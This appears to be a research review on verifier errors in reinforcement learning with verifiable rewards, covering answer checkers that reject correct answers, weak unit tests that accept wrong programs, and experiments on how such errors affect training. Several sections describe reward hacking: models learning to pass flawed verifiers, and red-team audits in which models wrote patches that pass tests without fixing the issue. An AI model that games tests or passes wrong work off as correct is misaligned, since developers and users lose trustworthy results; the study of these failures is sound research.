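Most errors by rule-based answer checkers are false negatives. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on answers from a strong open model, using GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was correct. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder set of mathematics problems. On general science questions, one checker rejected 53% of correct answers. The false negative rate was higher for stronger models, because they solve more of the problems whose answers are hard to compare.

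Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a checker fails 14% of the correct ones at random and passes no wrong ones. Its verdict then carries 0.69 bits of information about whether an answer is correct. In practice, wrongful rejections depend on how the model writes its answer, so the model can learn to avoid some of them. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a checker rejected correct answers written in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. Such rejections are harder to avoid when the checker doesn't handle any form of the answer well, as with a set or an interval.

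Verifiers reject many answers because of how they are written rather than because of their mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 stored answers in ways that could not change their meaning and ran the rewrites through four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on half of the rewrites. Under the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a period at the end of an answer could be enough to cause a rejection. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the figures don't give the error rates in training.

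Xin also found false positives from a checker that accepts any number within 0.01% of the stored answer. It correctly rejects 5,051 as the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which is 5,050, but accepts 20,101 as the sum from 1 to 200, which is 20,100. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the stored answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the stored answer was 10,000 or more.

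Correcting false negatives modestly improves training. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck each answer that a rule-based checker rejected. After training on the combined verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% after training with the rule-based checker alone. On general science, where the checker rejected more correct answers, the advantage grew to 3.6 points.

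*TinyV* (2025) used a similar second check and reported faster learning and a better final result. According to *Checking the Checkers*, 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers in TinyV's audit were correct. This isn't a false negative rate, because it is a share of the rejected answers rather than of the correct ones.

Adding a second verifier can also add false positives. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to judge answers, and it did better than the untuned version on a fixed set of examples. During training, however, the policy learned to produce patterns that this judge wrongly accepted, and the policy's true accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

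### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The 99% figure is based on whether an attempt's final answer is right. If the developer wants the model to learn sound reasoning, a right answer reached by a lucky guess is a false positive.

The number of possible answers affects how often a guess passes. Suppose a model solves 10% of its problems by sound reasoning and guesses on the rest. With five choices per question, as in the STaR experiments, 28% of its attempts pass, and 36% of those passes come from sound reasoning. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 99% of the passes come from sound reasoning.

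Real models do better than blind guessing, so only direct inspection can show how often they reach right answers through faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models of that year on 32 questions. The share of right answers with faulty reasoning ranged from 4 in 29 for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini. These rates are much higher than would be expected in general, because the researchers chose questions on which every right answer from an earlier model had come from faulty reasoning.

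Many mistakes in the working are also harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that contained a reasoning error but reached the right answer, and only two lacked a valid argument for it. In one of the two, the task was to count the values of a certain kind below 14. The argument was faulty, but the values counted do lie below 14, so the total was right.

Asking another model to read the working doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into 720 solutions and gave them to three model judges. Errors that left the final answer intact barely changed how often the judges accepted a solution. When the final answer was wrong, acceptance by two of the judges fell by 47 to 98 percentage points, so these judges mostly repeated the answer checker's work.

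### What verdicts alone cannot separate

More verdicts can't separate a wrong attempt from a correct one if both always pass, as with programs that differ only on untested inputs. Among attempts that pass, correct and wrong ones both have a pass rate of 100%, so J is zero within that set.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove three consequences for a verifier that never fails a correct attempt. They allow the developer a complete record of training, with every problem, attempt, verdict, gradient and set of weights. Two worlds could produce exactly the same record, one in which every passing attempt is correct and one in which some are wrong. It follows that:

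- No method that uses only the record can tell whether any passing attempts are wrong.
- Even if the developer knows that some are wrong, any method for labeling a given one as right or wrong will, in some world that fits the record, err at least half the time.
- No adjustment to training that relies on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong passes without also risking fewer correct ones.

These are worst-case results. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut and knows why it is wrong can act on that knowledge, but it is information that didn't come from the verdicts.

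Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint earned a pass. They first trained the model to imitate a mixture of 30% correct attempts, 30% wrong attempts that pass and 40% attempts that fail. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's attempts passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

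A positive J at the start of training did not stop the model from learning to make wrong attempts that pass. If the model's first attempts matched the mixture, all the correct ones passed and so did three in seven of the wrong ones, so J was 0.57. By the end, nearly all its wrong attempts were of the kind that pass, and J had fallen to about 0.01. The false positive rate rose because training changed which wrong attempts the model made, whereas the theory of random errors treats that rate as a property of the verifier.

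Whether training improves correctness can depend on the share of initial passes that are wrong. In a simpler simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness improved when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%. Wrong attempts contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the passes, so a larger share tends to reinforce itself.

The missing information has to come from a check that gives different results for right and wrong passes, such as tests on new inputs or human review. Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit. Their method adds an adjustment that makes the audited wrong attempts less likely, after removing any part of the adjustment that would change the overall pass rate. The probability that wrong passes lose then goes to correct ones. The model's final attempts were correct 97.2% of the time with audits of every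 passing attempt, and 95.2% of the time with audits of a random quarter.

The audits in this experiment were always right, and there was only one shortcut to find, so a quarter may not be enough elsewhere. In a separate arithmetic experiment, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) found that random errors mostly delayed learning, but consistent false positives could stop it or make accuracy collapse, even if they were rare at the start.

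## False positives from weak unit tests

Unit tests tend to make consistent errors, because they run a program on a few chosen inputs and ignore the rest. Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. A model writes this Python function:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

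The expression `year % 4` gives the remainder after dividing the year by 4, so the function leaves out the exception for centuries. Three reasonable tests miss the mistake:

| Year | Correct answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | True | True |
| 2023 | False | False |
| 2000 | True | True |

The function passes, although it would wrongly call 1900 a leap year.

Developers often judge a set of tests by line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Any one of these tests gives full coverage because the function has only one line to run. Line coverage can't reveal this mistake because the model left out a rule, and a missing rule has no line to run. For training, at least one test needs to give different results for a correct program and for the wrong programs the model is likely to write.

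Adding tests helps only if they include inputs that expose the mistake. A hundred tests on years between 1901 and 2099 would all miss it, because the only century year in that range is 2000. With years drawn at random from 1 to 3000, three tests would catch it about 2% of the time and 105 tests about 55% of the time.

### A reward that does not average out

If a verifier passes 5% of wrong attempts at random, a given wrong program earns an average reward of 0.05 over many attempts, while a correct one earns 1. The incorrect leap-year function passes the tests every time, so it also earns 1. Repeating the problem doesn't average out this error, because the tests make it on every attempt.

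Suppose a group of eight attempts contains one correct program, three that pass despite the leap-year mistake, and four that fail. Half the group passes, so GRPO gives each passing program an advantage of +1, and three-quarters of the total positive advantage goes to programs with the mistake. Expert iteration would likewise imitate three wrong programs for every correct one. As in the digit-replacement experiment, a positive Youden's index doesn't prevent this.

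### How often tests accept wrong programs

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a DeepMind system for programming contests, includes an early measurement of how often wrong programs pass unit tests. From each of several collections, the researchers took 50 problems for which a model had written a passing program, and read one such program per problem. They found that 30% of these programs were wrong in HumanEval, which had about 8 tests per problem, and 60% were wrong in APPS, which had 21. One likely reason for the higher rate in APPS is that the model had 10,000 tries at each problem, compared with 200 in HumanEval, and so had more chances to produce a wrong program that passed.

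MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about 3 tests per task. The EvalPlus project extended it into MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled 16 programs per task from a small model before training it. Of the programs that passed MBPP's own tests, 15.3% failed the extra tests in MBPP+.

Longer programming tasks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model edits the project's code, and the edit, called a patch, must pass a set of tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models for patches that would pass without resolving the issue, then ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix, which the project's developers had accepted.

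The tests for 11 of 49 SWE-bench tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch by Claude Sonnet 4 that behaved differently from the reference fix. In R2E-Gym, a collection used for training, the tests for 2 to 4 of 16 tasks accepted a wrong patch. The audit's first version, in June 2026, put the rates for the two collections at 25% to 28.5%. Rajan lowered the SWE-bench figure after finding that the tests for three of the tasks had accepted only the reference fix.

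The rate depends heavily on how thoroughly someone checks the patches. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, it rose from 22.4% to 57.8%, or to 32.0% when part of the reference fix was hidden from the model. A patch can also differ from the reference without being wrong. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions, the rates were 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one.

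These figures show what the tests allow when a model deliberately tries to get past them. To see what passes in ordinary use, Rajan also examined attempts that developers had released as training data because the attempts passed. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked patches that a model with 9 billion weights wrote for tasks from the SWE-Gym collection.

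| Source of the passing attempts | Attempts checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data | 384 | 2.3% |
| A 9-billion-weight model on SWE-Gym | 1,854 | 26.1% |

The SWE-Gym figure counts each distinct patch once and comes from different tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. It is also conservative, because a patch counted as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked. Another 37.3% of the patches remained undecided. In Rajan's audit, language models made the final judgments, and no person labeled the cases. One wrong fix set a website cookie for every subdomain when the user had chosen an option meant to prevent that.

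Most discussions of false positives don't separate honest wrong attempts from deliberate exploitation. In an honest wrong attempt, the model tries to solve the task but misses something, as in the leap-year example. In deliberate exploitation, it tries to pass the tests without doing the task. Both earn the same reward, but a habit of exploiting tests could carry over to many tasks, while a mistake about leap years has little use elsewhere. Rajan cites research in which models that learned to exploit tests during training later misbehaved more broadly. The released training data contained some patches tailored to the tests as well as incomplete fixes. Zhang searched the false positives from the MBPP experiment for signs of exploitation and found none.

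### The preregistered experiment

In the first version, Rajan measured the tests but not their effect on a model trained on them, and called for an experiment to measure that effect. Zhang ran one on MBPP, recording the design and main criteria before collecting the data.

Zhang used GRPO to train two sets of copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks. One set was rewarded for passing MBPP's original tests, and the other for passing the extra tests from MBPP+. Everything else was the same, including the 400 training steps, groups of eight attempts and five random seeds. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets on 292 tasks they had not trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval.

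The models trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The upper bound used for the main criterion was 0.75. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss below 1.5 points was acceptably small, so the weak tests met the criterion. During training, the weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the strong ones, with no matching difference in ability.

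Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The upper bound stayed below 1.5 points for both, although Llama's results on the MBPP tasks alone were too uncertain to meet the criterion.

| | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between false positives per task before and during training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
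| Share of audited false positives that were truly wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Trend in the false positive share of rewarded attempts | Flat | Falling | Flat |

The correlations show that a check that takes little compute can find the weak tests before training starts. For Qwen, false positives made up 45.9% of rewarded attempts on the tasks that the check flagged and 2.1% on the others.

Zhang audited all 2,821 of Qwen's false positives because a program that fails the extra tests isn't necessarily wrong. Some of those tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the task didn't allow, and some programs followed a different convention or ran out of time. The estimated share of wrong code fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6% as the audit identified more of these cases. The plausible range is still wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in a few tasks. The audit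 of Llama's programs was less thorough, so Llama's higher figure may not reflect a real difference.

About 15% of Qwen's rewarded attempts were false positives at both the start and the end of training. To see whether the share would rise later in training, Zhang ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and again found no rise. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong because the test could probably have detected a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps. The Llama result is weaker because the test had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points over the whole run.

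Most of the mistakes predated training. Of 11 wrong outputs that recurred during training, 9 were already at least as common among the false positives from the untrained models. The task with the most false positives had 55 truly wrong programs, and no two were identical, so the model was not repeating one program for the reward. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new ones.

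The experiment can't show that weak tests are harmless in general. Training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, so a loss of 1.5 points would have cancelled most of the gain. Even the measured upper bound of 0.75 points is about a third of the gain. The models were small, the tasks were short, and the longer runs reused the same 250 tasks. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer programs.

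The average could also hide damage on particular tasks. On the 47 held-out tasks where the original tests were weak, the Qwen models trained on the stronger tests scored 1.6 points higher than those trained on the original tests. But for DeepSeek the difference was 1.4 points in the opposite direction, so the Qwen result may be due to chance.

### When consistent errors stop or reverse learning

Egashira and colleagues saw much worse outcomes in their arithmetic experiment. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added false positives that followed a fixed rule.

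In one version, the verifier also passed answers that were close to the correct one. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. Most groups then contained only passes, so the model stopped learning well below the accuracy reached with a perfect verifier.

In another version, the verifier passed any attempt that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic, and accuracy leveled off. When the word was "python", the model wrote what looked like computer code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

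Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common the rewarded behavior is at the start and whether it tends to accompany correct answers:

- A common behavior that accompanies correct answers leads to a plateau.
- A common behavior that accompanies wrong answers leads to collapse.
- A rare behavior that accompanies correct answers can spread along with them and also cause a plateau.
- A rare behavior that accompanies wrong answers tends to die out.

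The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to final accuracy. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, fewer wrong answers could pass, but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided reward may have pushed the model toward consistently high or low estimates.

Several differences could explain why Zhang saw so little damage. One is that the arithmetic verifier had the same flaw on every problem, so a single habit earned reward everywhere. The experiments with tiny changes to a model showed that such a habit can take very few bits to strengthen. In MBPP, a mistake usually passes because of a gap in one task's tests, and learning it earns nothing on the next task. Also, about two-thirds of the tasks Zhang could score had no detectable false positives before training, so most of the reward still favored correct programs.

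The wrong programs in MBPP also came from serious attempts at the task, so rewarding them may strengthen the same general behaviors that produce correct programs. If Egashira and colleagues' explanation is right, training would then plateau rather than collapse.

Zhang's runs may have been too short to reach a plateau. The published totals imply about 6,400 attempts in each 400-step run, compared with 128,000 in the arithmetic runs. The arithmetic models' false positive rate approached 100% by step 50, after about 12,800 attempts. A plateau is also much harder to see in an accuracy gain of two or three points than in a gain of 70 points.

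No experiment has separated these explanations. If the shared flaw causes the damage, unit tests with the same weakness across many tasks, such as accepting numbers that are only roughly right, could cause similar damage. The MBPP result would then be weak evidence about such tests.

Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier once every ten steps mostly removed the plateau, but preventing the collapse required using one every second step. In most cases, the model kept the rewarded habit but combined it with correct arithmetic.

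### Whether stronger tests train better models

Three experiments with larger models tested whether catching more wrong programs improves training. For programming contest problems, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, had a language model write programs that passed only some of the existing tests. They then generated new tests to expose the remaining faults and selected those that caught different mistakes, ending up with about 200 tests per problem instead of 100.

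Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, had a language model write plausible but wrong patches for repository tasks from three training collections. In 5,351 of 17,861 tasks, one of these patches received full reward. They strengthened the tests for most of these tasks and trained a model with 4 billion weights on 4,889 of them, once with the old tests and once with the new ones. The third experiment, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, added tests to 143 of the 512 SWE-Gym tasks in their training set.

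| Training tasks | Model size | Benchmark | Score with weaker tests | Score with stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | 32 billion | LiveCodeBench | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| Three repository collections | 4 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 55.5 | 59.1 |
| SWE-Gym | 9 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| SWE-Gym | 9 billion | SWE-bench Pro | 56.2 | 57.3 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with stronger tests reached 59.1% at step 200, while the model trained with weaker tests never exceeded 55.5% through step 350. The first model also scored higher at every step where the researchers compared the two. However, most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single run of each version. In the SWE-Gym experiment, scores on a similar benchmark typically varied by 1 to 2 points between runs with different seeds, so the 3.6-point gap suggests that stronger tests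 help but doesn't prove it.

The SWE-Gym changes were within the normal variation between runs. One reason may be that the new tests covered only about a quarter of the tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives. Liu and colleagues chose only tasks with known weaknesses and changed the tests for all of them. They also trained for longer than the SWE-Gym runs, which stopped after 80 steps.

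In the SWE-Gym experiment, the new tests lowered the training reward by about 13 points on the tasks that had them. The reward fell by nearly as much when Zhang, Xu and colleagues applied the same tests to patches from models that had never trained on them, so the drop doesn't mean the model had become worse. Training on the new tests raised the rate of passing them by only 0.4 points in one comparison and 1.8 in another, so the model barely learned to avoid the mistakes they catch.

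The benchmarks can also fail to show an improvement, because their own tests accept some wrong patches. A model that learned to write fewer of these patches might get the same score as before.

### What repairs cost

Generated tests can remove most false positives. For CodeContests, the dataset used for AlphaCode, the researchers made new test inputs by altering existing ones, for example by changing numbers or swapping characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output. They also dropped problems with too few tests from the evaluation sets. The average number of tests per problem rose from 12 to 204, and the share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%.

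But the new tests introduced false negatives. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) took programs that CodeContests listed as correct and ran them on the collection's tests. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these programs failed. Some problems had several valid answers, but the tests accepted only one. Others had altered test inputs that broke the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description required a positive number.

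Chambon, Zheng and colleagues at Meta (2026) added 430,215 correctness tests to a version of CodeContests for *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, but after careful cleaning they kept only 2,723 of its 12,275 problems. They point out that when a program labelled correct fails a new test, the test, the label or the problem itself may be wrong. They accepted losing some usable problems to make the verdicts more reliable.

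Another approach is to train a model to write tests. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), requires that a correct program pass each test and that a particular wrong program fail it. Rewarding only the first requirement produces trivial tests, while demanding both from the start gives a small model almost no reward to learn from. The researchers therefore trained on the first requirement alone, then added the second.

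*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a test writer against wrong programs chosen because they pass the writer's current tests. In the final evaluation, 37.0% of its tests had the correct expected output and exposed a fault, compared with 16.2% for an earlier method. The other 63.0% were invalid or missed the fault.

Running a test on both a correct and a wrong program is a much better check than asking a model whether the test works. In Rajan's first repair experiment, 61.9% of the model-written tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. A language model judged that 7 of 8 weak tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan later required each test to accept the reference fix and reject the wrong patch. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

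A test can meet both conditions and still reject other correct programs. In one SWE-Gym task, the bug report called for a warning without giving its wording, but the test required the exact sentence the project's developers had used. Zhang, Xu and colleagues judged that 55% of the 2,001 tasks they examined had a test that rejected some correct fixes. They removed such tasks or added the missing requirement to the description. At equal size and similar difficulty, the resulting training set raised scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. In this experiment, correcting false negatives helped more than the partial repair of false positives.

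Developers can reduce the damage from faulty new tests by giving partial credit. Zhang, Yan and colleagues gave a reward of 1.1 for passing every test and up to 0.1 for passing some of them. A correct program that fails one bad test still loses most of its reward, but it ranks above programs that fail many tests. The scheme raised the LiveCodeBench score from 67.8 to 68.4.

Even extensive repairs leave some weak tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, which Rajan reports took 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan then sampled 100 of the 642 tasks still in the benchmark and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to get wrong patches past their tests. It succeeded on 23.
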